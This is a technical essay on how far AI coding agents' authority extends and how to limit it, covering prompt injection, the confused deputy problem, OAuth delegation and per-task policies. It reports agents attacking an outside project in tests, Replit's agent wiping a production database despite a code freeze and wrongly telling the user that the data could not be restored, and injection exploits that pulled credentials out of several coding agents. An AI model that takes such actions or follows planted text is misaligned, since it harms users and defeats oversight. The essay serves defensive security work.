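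One answer is therefore that the agents broke no rule and the people who set up the test are at fault. An agent has only its instructions and permissions to go by. If both allow an action, calling it unauthorized afterwards holds the agent to a limit that nobody wrote down, and may distract from the design error. This view has the practical advantage of encouraging operators to state limits in advance and enforce them.

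The other answer is that an agent has only the authority its assignment gives it. Anthropic's approval classifier, a separate model that checks proposed actions, applies a strict version of this rule. It treats everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized "until the user says otherwise". Saltzer and Schroeder gave designers related advice in 1975, which was to base access on permission rather than exclusion. A list of prohibitions will always have gaps, and a persistent agent is likely to find some of them.

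For the attack on the open-source project, the second answer is more convincing. AISI could not have authorized the attack, because the project belonged to someone else. GitHub also confirmed that some of the agents' actions violated its existing terms of service. In some runs, AISI's own prompt mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the prohibited route in seven of 10 such runs.

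The branch example is harder because the user could have authorized the deletion, and the only question is whether they did. Applied literally, Anthropic's rule would also treat an agent's choice of which file to read next as unauthorized, and no agent could work that way. Anthropic avoids this by letting agents read and edit files within the project without a check by the classifier. In practice, an agent needs clearer permission as an action becomes harder to reverse or affects more people.

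Explicit rules seem to change what agents do. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) returned to the point where the model was about to submit its malicious code. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, then let it continue with simulated tools. With 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample. When the researchers asked it directly, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Attacks became less frequent only when the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", after which the model attacked in three of 25 samples.

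So a written prohibition worked in most samples where evidence of harm had not, but a 12% failure rate is far too high for an action like this. An instruction in the user's own prompt might work better than one in a summary. Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions as Mythos 5. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, but Järviniemi and colleagues suspect this was partly because it more often recognized that it might be in an alignment test.

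### A deleted production database

An agent can also ignore an explicit rule in ordinary use. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to make no changes without his permission. The agent still ran a command that wiped the application's production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin publicly posted his exchange with the agent.

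The agent already had working access to the live database, so it did not need to steal a password or escape from a sandbox. This was an authority failure, and it broke a clear instruction. The agent later wrote that it had panicked when database queries came back empty. That is weak evidence of the cause, as Anthropic's experience with its own models' explanations suggests. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

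Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion and called it unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones, so that an agent working on a new version of an application would no longer work on its live data. It also announced work on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change any code. Separating the databases protects live records even if the agent ignores an instruction, such as Lemkin's freeze.

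## Prompt injection against an agent that holds credentials

In the Replit and AISI incidents, agents misused their access without any attacker. Prompt injection lets an outsider direct the same kind of access. Security engineers call an agent manipulated this way a confused deputy, meaning a program tricked into using its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority.

### Hardy's compiler

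Norm Hardy, a software architect, named the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). His example came from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output.

The compiler kept statistics about its own use in a file in a system directory, so Hardy's team gave it permission to write to files in that directory. The directory also held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file, the operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing records.

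Hardy considered the obvious repairs and rejected them. If the compiler refused to write to other directories, customers would lose a useful feature. If it refused to write only to the system directory, it would block people with a legitimate right to use that directory. A check for the billing file alone would leave other sensitive files exposed. The code that wrote the output was correct until the team gave the compiler the extra permission.

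Hardy traced the fault to "authority stemming from two sources". The compiler used the customer's authority to write debugging output and its own to write statistics, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which one to apply. The team added a way to switch between the two, and soon found that some programs needed more than two authorities.

He preferred a design based on capabilities. A capability identifies an object and carries permission to use it. Customers would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing the file's name. A customer with no right to the billing file would not have a capability for it, and so could not give one to the compiler.

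Most of the roles carry over to the coding agent on the developer's laptop:

| At Tymshare | On the laptop |
| --- | --- |
| The customer who supplied the file name | The outsider who wrote the ticket or web page |
| The file name | The planted text |
| The compiler | The agent |
| Permission to write in the system directory | The developer's tokens, keys and open sessions |
| The operating system that checked the permission | The service that checks the token |
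| The billing records | Passwords, customer data or source code |

At Tymshare, the person who ran the compiler was also the attacker. With a coding agent, the developer who starts it is usually honest, and the attacker is someone else who wrote text the agent reads while working. Checking who started the agent therefore doesn't stop the attack.

The analogy fails because the compiler was a fixed program. A file name could change where its output went, but the rest of its behavior was set in code that an engineer could read. With an agent there is "no fixed program to analyze", as Christodorescu and colleagues put it, because the agent in effect writes a new program for each task. A sentence in a ticket can change which files the agent opens, which tools it calls and what it sends.

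This also weakens Hardy's remedy. If a compiler has one capability for the statistics file and another for the output file, its code uses each for the right job. An agent with two capabilities chooses between them using the same model that has just read the attacker's text. But an agent can't use a capability it doesn't have and can't obtain, so limiting which capabilities it holds works even when the model chooses badly.

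### The chance of a successful attack and its cost

The risk from prompt injection depends on how likely a hostile document is to change what the agent does, and on how much harm the agent could then do with its access. Training and filters mainly reduce the likelihood, while limiting permissions mainly reduces the harm.

Let *p* be the chance that one hostile document succeeds. If *p* is the same for every document and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* documents is:

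```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

Suppose a company's agents read 400 hostile documents in a year. If each document has a 0.5% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one successful attack is 86.5%. With a model ten times as resistant, each document has a 0.05% chance, and the chance of at least one successful attack falls to 18.1%.

Now suppose that each success costs the company $1 million if the agent has an organization-wide token, and $10,000 if its token covers one repository. The average yearly loss is the number of documents times the success rate times the cost of each success. All these figures are invented:

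| Success rate | Chance of at least one success | Average number of successes | Average loss, wide token | Average loss, narrow token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 86.5% | 2 | $2,000,000 | $20,000 |
| 0.05% | 18.1% | 0.2 | $200,000 | $2,000 |

Narrowing the token doesn't change the 86.5% chance of a successful attack, so the company should still expect one, but it would cost about $10,000 instead of $1 million. The more resistant model makes a successful attack unlikely, but one that succeeds with the wide token still costs the full $1 million. A company that could absorb several $10,000 losses but would go under after losing $1 million has a reason to narrow the token first, regardless of which option has the lower average loss.

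The more resistant model also helps less as agents read more. At a success rate of 0.05% per hostile document, 4,000 such documents bring the chance of at least one success back to 86.5%. Each success with the narrow token still costs $10,000, but the total grows with the number of successes.

The least realistic assumption here is that attempts are independent. Attackers copy text that works, and 400 copies of the same text sent to the same model will tend to succeed or fail together. The average at the 0.5% rate is still two successes, but a year without any is more likely than the formula implies, and a year with some will tend to have more of them.

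Attackers can also raise the success rate by rewriting a document until the injection works. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that attackers can use search and optimization to find inputs that look harmless but make a model break its policy. Even if a guard makes the right decision 99% of the time, attackers can search for the inputs it gets wrong.

### Novee's tests of three coding agents

A company can run a coding agent as an automated job in its code repository, for example to respond when someone files an issue (a bug report or request). In a public repository, that person may be a stranger. The machine that runs the job may also hold tokens for the repository and other services.

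Elad Meged of the security company Novee tested three agents in this arrangement: Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. He tested each one against its vendor's own repository with default settings, so the vendors could not blame a customer's configuration, as Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, points out. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that a single untrusted issue could be enough to compromise a workflow. Meged presented the full results at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026:

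| Agent | Boundary that failed | Result | Vendor response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Checks meant to block dangerous commands | Meged could run his own code, read files and take GitHub and Anthropic credentials | Several patches and a public vulnerability record |
| Gemini CLI | Separation between a restricted process and the process that started it | Credential theft, with a possible route to tampering with software that others use | A severity rating of 10 out of 10 and a redesigned trust model |
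| Codex | Separation between two stages of a workflow | Instructions planted in the first stage directed the second, which had more privileges | Separate, isolated jobs for the stages |

Anthropic needed several attempts to fix the problem. Claude Code put commands through 23 security checks, but the checker treated one option as harmless text, while the program that ran the command did not. Anthropic then removed the agent's shell access. According to Witts, Meged still got secrets out, first through read commands that Claude Code approved automatically and finally through public download counters on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Separately, Microsoft (2026) found that the same Claude Code automation could expose a workflow's secrets when the agent processed untrusted GitHub content.

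Google's fix changed how Gemini CLI decides whether to trust a folder when no person is present. GitLab's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), an entry in a database of security advisories, warns that the change may affect existing workflows.

The weak point in Codex was `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions for the agent. The first stage could write to the file, and the second stage loaded it as trusted. OpenAI now documents the file as untrusted input and separates the stages in its own repository. Underhill notes that other organizations with similar multi-stage workflows may still be vulnerable.

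Meged attributes all three to the same flaw, in which the product marks something as safe at one stage and a later component uses it with more authority than the original decision allowed for. Hardy's compiler failed in a similar way when code that had been safe started running with a broader permission.

Witts reports that the vendors have patched all the vulnerabilities. But the tests give reason to doubt that software outside the model is the dependable part of an agent, since the command checks and the separation between processes were both outside the model and both failed.

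### Adversa's finding in Copilot CLI

GitHub Copilot CLI is a coding agent that runs in the terminal. The security company Adversa AI tested it in autopilot mode, in which it carries out steps without stopping to ask. Adversa had the agent read one web page containing hidden instructions, which were scrambled so that safety filters could not read them. According to Heaton, the agent unscrambled the text itself and then treated it as its own plan.

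Twenty-eight seconds later, the attacker's server received the contents of a file that many projects use to store production passwords and keys. Nothing on the screen showed that the contents had been sent.

One model carried out the attack in 50% of attempts, while two others refused. Adversa points out that users who leave model selection on automatic don't see which model they get.

GitHub declined to classify the finding as a vulnerability because the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content. This argument has some merit, since Autopilot is meant to act without asking and the attack did not depend on a forged token or a broken sandbox. In Gemini CLI, by contrast, Meged got past restrictions the product was supposed to enforce.

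Still, someone who asks an agent to read a web page has not agreed to send a password file to whoever wrote the page. And if the product picks the model, the user is hardly responsible for getting the one that complies half the time. GitHub's decision also means that customers shouldn't count on a patch. Heaton's first recommendation is to keep production secrets off developers' machines. In Adversa's test, that would have left no production passwords in the file for the agent to send, whichever model was running.

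### The argument for limiting access first

Both cases lend some support to the view that companies should limit an agent's access before they put effort into detecting injections. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A useful agent reads text that outsiders can write.
2. Some injections will get past the model and its filters.
3. A successful injection can do no more than the agent's reach allows.
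4. Software outside the model can limit that reach, and nothing the model reads can change the limit.
5. Limiting reach should therefore come first, because the limit still holds after detection has failed.

The first premise is hard to dispute for a coding agent, which reads issues and web pages and may also load skills that strangers wrote. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* cites an audit of nearly 4,000 skills on the ClawHub marketplace, in which more than a third had at least one security flaw.

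The evidence for the second premise is strong but partly dated. The same article cites an analysis of 78 studies, published in January 2026, in which every coding agent tested was vulnerable and attacks adapted to the defenses succeeded more than 85% of the time. Newer models may do much better. But Christodorescu and colleagues point out that engineers can formally verify security properties of some traditional systems, while they cannot prove that a language model will always enforce a policy. This limit applies to newer models too. Adversa's scrambled page also shows how a filter can miss instructions that the agent can read.

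The third premise is true almost by definition if reach includes everything the agent can affect indirectly. In Codex, the first stage had fewer privileges than the second, but it could write a file whose instructions the second stage followed, so its reach included the second stage's privileges. A company that assessed each stage separately would have underestimated the harm that a stranger's issue could cause.

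Novee's results count most against the fourth premise. A checker that has to decide whether an arbitrary shell command is safe can be wrong in many ways. A code-hosting service that accepts a token for only one repository makes a much simpler decision, and a password that isn't on the machine requires no decision. The premise is therefore more reliable for narrow credentials and secrets kept off the machine than for software that checks commands.

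Where the software enforces the limit also matters. Browser agents often work through clicks and keystrokes, and rules about individual clicks are hard to write because a single click reveals little about what the agent is doing. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that instead checks the messages the browser sends to websites, where an action such as posting a comment is easier to recognize.

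With those qualifications, the argument holds for access that the task doesn't need. Removing that access doesn't hinder the task, and it also protects against an overeager agent, which an injection detector would not catch because nobody has injected anything.

#### Useful tasks need dangerous permissions

An agent that deploys software needs permission to deploy it, so even after a company removes every permission the agent doesn't need, the ones that remain may still be the most damaging. In the invented example, there may be no narrow token that would reduce the loss from $1 million to $10,000.

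Engineers can sometimes address this by splitting the work. OpenAI's fix for Codex separates the workspace that a stranger's text can influence from the more privileged stage. Engineers can often separate secrets too. The program around a model may need a key to contact the model, but the commands that the model requests don't need to read that key.

Splitting has limits, though. A support agent must read what a customer writes to decide whether to issue a refund. Its developer could pass only a few fields to a separate refund program, but an attacker's text would still influence those fields. For refunds below any cap, the company depends on the model's judgment or on someone checking it.

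#### An injected action can stay within scope

Some attacks use only actions the agent is allowed to take. In OWASP's example of the hijacked email assistant, the assistant has permission to run the search and forward the message, so the mail service has no basis for blocking either. Similarly, the final Claude Code attack sent secrets out through channels the product had already approved.

This objection is harder to answer because the harm comes from the combination of permitted actions. Data-flow rules, which control where information may go after an agent reads it, can stop some of these leaks. They would do less against an attack that persuades the agent to do its own job badly. Suppose the developer asks for a fix to a failing login test, and text in the ticket persuades the agent to weaken the password check until the test passes. The agent edits only the file it was supposed to edit,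 so someone has to review the change itself to catch the problem.

### The case for resistant models and separated instructions

Supporters of more resistant models can cite the refund and login examples. A model that ignores planted text protects the permissions a task needs as well as the ones it doesn't. It also protects people who never configure anything, which matters because many companies don't configure their agents well enough. In Adversa's test, an attack that worked half the time failed after a change of model, which is direct evidence that the choice of model matters.

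Heaton does not report how many attempts the two resistant models refused, which limits what that evidence shows. At 95% confidence, ten refusals in a row would be compatible with a true attack success rate as high as 26%. It would take about 600 in a row to support a rate below 0.5%, and even then only for that attack. Vendors have begun to publish injection rates for Claude Code and Codex, but an attacker who adapts to a model may succeed more often than any fixed set of tests.

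Other researchers want to design agents that separate instructions from data, so that less depends on the model detecting an attack. In two such designs, CaMeL and FIDES, the agent first writes code to carry out the user's request. Other software can then analyze that code, including where its data would go, and compare it with the user's goal. Like Hardy, the user then has a program that can be inspected before it runs, which an ordinary agent doesn't provide.

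Christodorescu and colleagues point out that these designs assume tools with clear meanings, such as "read issue 745". Coding agents rely on shells, whose meaning is much less clear because they accept any command. A plan made in advance may also be too rigid when the agent has to respond to what it finds, such as an issue that turns out to depend on another.

Web browsers show that separation can work even when outside code is useful. They routinely run strangers' code, but they usually know which address each script came from and can restrict it accordingly. The website's owner also decides which scripts to include. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that agents lack both advantages, because the source of an instruction is hard to establish once it is in the prompt, and users expect the agent to find some of its instructions as it works.

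Until those designs suit ordinary coding work, most companies would do better to remove unneeded access first. On the developer's laptop, that means replacing the organization-wide token and moving the production passwords elsewhere. Both changes reduce the harm from an injection whichever model is running. After that, switching to a model that better resists injection may help more than narrowing the remaining permissions further.

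## Acting on behalf of a user

A narrower token limits what an agent can reach, but services may still treat every request as the developer's own. A company that wants to distinguish the agent's requests from the developer's, or give agents fewer rights than their users, has to decide whose identity goes into the token.

### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines the two main arrangements. It is a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

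With impersonation, the agent receives some or all of the user's rights, and the service cannot tell it apart from the user. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token identifies both the user and the agent acting for them.

Impersonation and delegation can each give an agent broad or limited access. A server can limit an impersonation token to one service, a few minutes or a single use, while a delegation token can cover everything the user owns. Delegation lets a service set rules for the combination of user and agent. For example, a code-hosting site could let a developer delete branches but refuse the same request from an agent working for that developer.

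NIST's *Back to the Future* points out that the coding agent on the developer's laptop is a case of impersonation. NIST expects consumer services to have more trouble with this than companies, because people give agents their passwords. An online shop can't control how its customers' agents identify themselves and may be unable to tell the agents from people. Work on issuing agents their own credentials, tied to a user's identity, is still at an early stage.

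### How a token exchange works

In a token exchange, a program trades one token for another that suits a particular request. Suppose the coding agent needs to read a ticket and the company uses delegation:

1. The agent's harness sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents the developer, and an actor token, which represents the agent.
2. The harness specifies the issue tracker as the audience and asks for permission to read tickets.
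3. The server authenticates the harness, validates both tokens and applies the company's policy. The subject token may include a `may_act` field that identifies who may act for the developer.
4. The server issues a new token, and the harness sends it to the tracker with the request.

The new token might contain:

| Part | Field | Value | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | `sub` | The developer | Identifies whose authority the agent is using |
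| Actor | `act` | The coding agent | Identifies who is using it |
| Audience | `aud` | The issue tracker | Other services should reject the token |
| Scope | `scope` | `tickets.read` | The agent can read tickets but not edit them |
| Expiry | `exp` | Ten minutes after issue | The tracker rejects later requests |

The actor token is optional. If the harness leaves it out, the exchange can only produce an impersonation token, which identifies only the developer to the tracker. Even with an actor token, the server might not include both identities in the result.

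The standard also leaves any narrowing of the new token to the server's policy. In the delegation example from Jones and colleagues, the new token has the same scope as the old one and expires 59 minutes after the old one does.

Requests that cover several services need care, because the server treats them as asking for every scope at every service. If an agent that needs to read tickets and write code asks for `read` and `write` at both the tracker and the repository in one request, it is requesting four permissions, including permission to change tickets. A separate exchange for each service would avoid this.

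### Narrowing authority at each step

Attenuation means narrowing authority each time someone passes it on. Suppose a user may access A, B, C and D, and the company allows the agent to access B, C, D and E. The task needs C and D, and the agent hands part of it to a sub-agent that needs only D. Each step keeps only what the previous set and the new limit have in common:

```
User                          {A, B, C, D}
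∩ agent      {B, C, D, E}  →  {B, C, D}
∩ task       {C, D}        →  {C, D}
∩ sub-agent  {D}           →  {D}
```

The intersection keeps the agent within both the user's limits and its own. The company may have barred all agents from A, perhaps the payroll system, so the user's right to open it should not carry over to the agent. E might be another team's repository, which the agent uses when it works for that team. If the service checked only the agent's permissions, this user could get into E by asking the agent. Hardy's customer reached Tymshare's billing file in much the same way. Both the user and the agent are allowed to access B, but this task doesn't need it.

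If *R* is the current set and *L* is the next limit, the new set *R* ∩ *L* contains nothing outside *R*. A sub-agent that needs C must therefore ask the agent, which still has it. If the task needs E, someone with authority over E has to grant the user access. In a real system, each letter should stand for an operation on a resource, not the whole resource.

The rule covers what the agent does for the user. An agent may also need to write to its own activity log, which the user should not be able to edit. It needs separate authority to write to the log, as Hardy's compiler did for its statistics file, and should never use that authority for the user's requests.

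#### What a broad service account changes

Now suppose the agent and sub-agent both connect through a service account that can access resources A to F. The service checks the account's permissions and allows access to all six. The user can get E through the agent, and the sub-agent can access six resources instead of one.

The company could have the agent's software check the user's permissions before it calls the service. But as with the read-only mail extension, an agent with a shell could get around that check if it found the account's key.

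Recording the whole chain of agents in a token doesn't solve this either. Token exchange lets a token list earlier actors, but Jones and colleagues call these entries "informational only". A service must base its decision on the token's main fields and the current actor. The authorization server therefore has to work out the intersection before it issues the token, and put it in the scope.

Some researchers enforce the narrowing in the token itself. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey, describes a system called CAPMAS that uses Macaroons, tokens whose holders can add restrictions but not remove them. Software chooses the scope by comparing the meaning of the task with the available permissions. The cryptography then prevents later agents from widening that scope, but it can't correct a scope that was too wide at the start.

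### What a valid token leaves unproved

As in the earlier ticket lookup, the tracker checks whether the token permits an action, not whether the developer asked for it. This is true even if the token names both the developer and the agent. If the developer asks the agent to close the ticket for the repaired test and it closes a different one, the tracker will accept the change as long as the token permits it.

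The token proves that the agent may edit tickets for the developer, but not that the developer asked for this edit. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, makes the same point about longer chains, in which a request passes from a person through an application, an agent and a tool. Each component can authenticate properly even when the final action no longer matches the request.

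Surapani and colleagues separate two records that a system would need to detect this. The first shows who passed authority to whom, and the second shows where information came from, such as the user's message, a retrieved document or another tool's output. An ordinary delegation token contains part of the first record and none of the second, so the tracker can't determine whether the agent closed the ticket because of the developer's request or a stranger's comment.

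Permission for one step of a task doesn't imply permission for the next. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an assistant prepares a report from approved records, has another agent review it and sends it to a recipient. The assistant may be allowed to read the records but not to upload them to an outside processing service, and it needs separate permission to share the draft with the reviewer. Each action needs permission even if it is a reasonable way to finish the report.

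*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes short-lived tokens that contain the details of one transaction, such as an order to buy 100 Microsoft shares. Each internal service that handles the order can check those details, but none can change the quantity without invalidating the token's signature.

But the issuing service can take the details from the program that requested the token. If the user said "sell" and the agent asked to buy, the token would protect the mistaken buy order from tampering. Catching that mistake requires comparing the order with what the user wanted. One approach that Zhou and Zhang describe ties the user's approval to a standardized description of the operation. A separate custodian holds the credentials and carries out only the operation that matches the description.

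### Answering people with different permissions

An agent can also expose information when it reads with one person's permissions and answers a group. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) describes a chief financial officer (CFO) who adds an agent to a workplace chat channel. A junior analyst asks about the third-quarter compensation budget. The agent opens budget files and executive salary schedules, which the CFO is allowed to read, and posts an answer that reveals the chief executive's salary to the whole channel.

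Every file check passed, but the checks applied to the CFO and not to the people reading the answer. (Kolhe's "audience" is these human readers, not the service named in a token.) The readers' permissions form another intersection:

| Reader | Budget | Salaries | Board papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CFO | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| HR manager | Yes | Yes | No |
| Junior analyst | Yes | No | No |
| **Everyone** | **Yes** | **No** | **No** |

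One option is to let the agent read all three sources, then filter its answer. The filter has to detect confidential information even when the model has reworded it. It might catch a salary figure but miss a statement that the chief executive earns four times as much as the finance director. The salaries also stay in the agent's prompt, where they can influence later answers.

Kolhe prefers the other option, giving the agent a credential that covers only what every reader may see. The agent then never reads the salary files, so it can't reveal salaries from them. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells identity software, but the reasoning holds whichever product a company uses.

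Limiting retrieval has costs, though:

- **Blocked answers:** Everyone in the channel might be allowed to know the total compensation budget, although calculating it requires individual salaries. A separate program could calculate the total and return only that number.
- **Large channels:** A single contractor can reduce the shared set to almost nothing. The agent could then answer the analyst privately, using only the analyst's permissions.
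- **New members:** Someone who joins the channel tomorrow may be able to read today's answer. The intersection reflects who was there when the agent looked up the information.
- **Wrong records:** If the permission records are out of date, the intersection will be wrong too.

For confidential records, limiting retrieval is the better default, with a filter as a second check. A filter alone makes more sense where a leak would only be embarrassing and broad answers are more useful.

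Kolhe also presents four critical vulnerabilities from 2025 as examples of the same pattern, but they fit it only loosely. In three of them, involving products from Anthropic, Microsoft and Salesforce, data went to an attacker's server. The attacker was not a member of a channel, so checking the members' permissions would not have stopped the leaks. In the fourth, ServiceNow's software failed to authenticate the person making the request, which let an attacker impersonate a user.

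### The state of the standards

Companies can already use some of these methods, but the standards for combining them are unfinished. As of early December 2026, the main work stands as follows:

| Work | What it covers | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OAuth token exchange | Trading one token for another, with impersonation or delegation | Published IETF standard |
| MCP authorization | Getting and using tokens for remote MCP servers | Final specification, July 2026; optional |
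| NIST's analysis of agent identity | Common mistakes and relevant standards | Blog post, August 2026; not a standard |
| Transaction tokens | Carrying one transaction's details between internal services | IETF draft, with a public demonstration |
| WIMSE | Identities and credentials for running programs | IETF drafts |
| AuthZEN Authorization API 1.0 | Asking a policy engine whether to allow a request | Final specification, January 2026; available in products |

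#### Model Context Protocol

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires a server to accept only tokens issued for that server and forbids it to pass on any others. This stops a server from using a token it received to act as the user elsewhere. Tabata (2026) writes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that the July changes clarify how to apply established OAuth practice and add no fundamentally new concepts.

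The rules can leave an agent with more access than it needs. When an agent needs another permission during a task, its software should request that permission together with the ones it already requested. For example, if the agent starts with permission to read files and later needs to write one, the software requests both permissions. This avoids breaking other work in progress, but the agent's access grows over the task unless something else removes permissions it no longer needs.

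The specification also covers only servers that communicate over HTTP, the web's standard protocol. Servers that run as local processes and exchange text directly with the agent's software should instead take credentials from their environment. On the developer's laptop, those credentials can be the same long-lived keys the agent could already find.

#### NIST

NIST recommends that companies build on existing standards instead of waiting for new ones made for agents. OAuth and SPIFFE can already provide short-lived credentials that work only at a specified service. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, for permissions more detailed than an ordinary scope. The post sets no requirements, and NIST plans further guidance.

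#### Transaction tokens and WIMSE

The working group has agreed on the text of the transaction token draft and aims to submit it to the IETF's steering group by December 2026. The tokens work only within one trust domain, a set of systems under common security controls. Services pass a token on unchanged, so the draft narrows authority mainly when a token is issued, not at each call. A sub-agent that should get only D would need a narrower token than the agent's.

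WIMSE is the IETF's working group on identity for running programs, which it calls workloads. *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (Campbell, Salowey and colleagues, 2026) defines a token tied to a cryptographic key. A program using the token must prove that it holds the private key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. This proof establishes which program is calling, but separate rules must set what the program may do. All seven of the group's documents were drafts in June, according to the IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)*. The group revised the credentials draft at the end of October.

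Several drafts propose ways to fill the gaps for agents. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that the existing standard lets a token list earlier actors but has no common rules for preserving and checking that list. Raut (2026), in *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, would add fields for the agent and for whoever started its work. Both are individual drafts, so a company that relied on either would risk having the format change or disappear.

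#### AuthZEN

The OpenID Foundation's *AuthZEN Working Group* has standardized how a service requests a decision from a separate policy engine. Nordic APIs' *AuthZEN* explains that the request can specify the requester, the intended action, the resource and the context, and that the engine returns "allow" or "deny". At least one vendor, Cerbos, supports the format in its product.

AuthZEN lets a company apply one policy across many services without writing a separate connection for each policy engine. It doesn't specify what the policy should be. An engine could check whether an action fits the user's task, but only if some other component gives it a reliable description of that task.

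### Revoking access during a long task

A developer may start an agent on a task that takes hours and then change their mind, or leave the company. Many services check only the signature and expiry of an agent's token, so they will keep accepting it until it expires, even after the developer has withdrawn the agent's access.

Token exchange can prolong the problem. In their standard, Jones and colleagues describe an exchange as a one-time event that doesn't closely link the old token to the new one. A company can set up its system so that revoking one token also cancels the other, but the standard doesn't require it.

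Suppose an agent gets a one-hour token at 14:00, and the developer withdraws its access at 14:05. The agent's work involves two further exchanges, each producing another one-hour token. How long its access lasts depends on what the authorization server checks:

- If the server checks the developer's permission at every exchange, it issues nothing after 14:05. The last token expires by 15:05.
- If the server checks only that the old token is still valid, the agent can exchange it just before 15:00 and exchange the second just before 16:00. The third token works until nearly 17:00.

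In the first case, the delay is at most the longest token lifetime, but in the second it can approach the sum of all the token lifetimes.

Shorter token lifetimes reduce the delay in both cases. A two-hour task needs at least 24 five-minute tokens, and the server can refuse to issue each new one. If the agent's software holds a refresh token, which lets it get new access tokens without asking the user again, the company has to revoke the refresh token too.

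Transaction tokens should last minutes at most, even during a long task, and services may not issue refresh tokens with them. But Tulshibagwale and colleagues allow a transaction token to outlast the token the program exchanged for it, if local policy permits. Campbell and colleagues suggest renewing WIMSE's identity tokens every few hours and make a list of blocked tokens optional, so an identity token may stay valid long after a transaction token has expired.

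Revoking tokens also doesn't cancel work the agent has already started. Zhou and Zhang point out that a sub-agent can continue after its parent changes plans, and a saved result can remain after the agent loses access to the source. A message may also be queued under an approval that somebody has since withdrawn.

Shared sub-agents are harder to handle. A system called VERA lets a shared agent keep its access as long as one independent chain of authorization remains. If two developers use the same review agent and one withdraws permission, the agent can keep working for the other. It should still stop the task for the developer who withdrew, so the system needs to track which task each action belongs to.

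A company that needs to stop an agent quickly should therefore shut down its harness, refuse new exchanges, stop its sub-agents and cancel queued actions. Immediately before a deletion, payment or other action that is hard to undo, the service should check with the authorization server that the permission is still valid. That adds a request and a short delay, but it stops an agent from deleting a database with permission that someone withdrew an hour earlier.

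## Setting permissions for each task

A delegated token can carry very narrow permissions, but someone has to choose them first. Most organizations choose them by job, using role-based access control. An administrator assigns permissions to a role, such as "backend developer", and everyone in that role receives them. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) dates the method to the 1990s, when it made permissions manageable for large companies. But a role has to cover everything its holder might do, so most of its permissions are unnecessary for any one task.

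Companies accepted this because it was impractical for someone to change an employee's permissions for every new task. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that agents remove this obstacle. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can read it and choose permissions before the agent starts.

This is difficult because the text usually gives a goal but not the steps, and the access a task needs depends on which steps the agent chooses.

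### Four places to set a limit

Suppose the agent fixing the failing test needs to read one ticket in the company's issue tracker. Its access could have a limit at four points:

| Limit on | In the issue tracker |
| --- | --- |
| Visible tools | The model sees a tool for reading tickets but none for deleting them |
| Calls | The software refuses a request to delete a ticket, even if the model makes one |
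| Arguments | The agent can read ticket 1182 but no other |
| Returned data | The ticket arrives without the customer's contact details |

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several agent frameworks and found that they limit which tools the model can use but, by default, don't check whether each call is authorized.

Ordinary OAuth scopes also don't limit an action's arguments, such as the amount or recipient of a transfer. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to transfer $100 to Bob, but whose bank can only grant permission for transfers in general. A scope for transfers up to $500 would help a little, but no scope written in advance can express "a quarter of my Citi balance".

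Limits on returned data apply before the agent reads anything, whereas data-flow rules apply afterwards.

### From the request to the end of the task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes a policy for each task and checks the agent's tool calls against it. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) adds a way to keep credentials away from the agent. Together, these methods could handle the failing test from start to finish.

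#### Derive a policy

In Progent, a language model receives the user's request and a list of the available tools. At this point it has seen no file, ticket or web page that an outsider could have written. Suppose the developer asks for a fix to a failing login test in the folder `/work/shop`. A simplified policy might be:

```
forbid  read_file   if path ends in ".env"
allow   read_file   if path is inside /work/shop
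allow   edit_file   if path is inside /work/shop/src
allow   run_tests   if target is tests/test_login.py
```

The company wrote the first rule, which applies to every task, and the model wrote the other three. Progent checks the company's rules first, and a policy for a single task can't override them. The agent can edit the source code but not the tests, so it can't make the login test pass by rewriting it.

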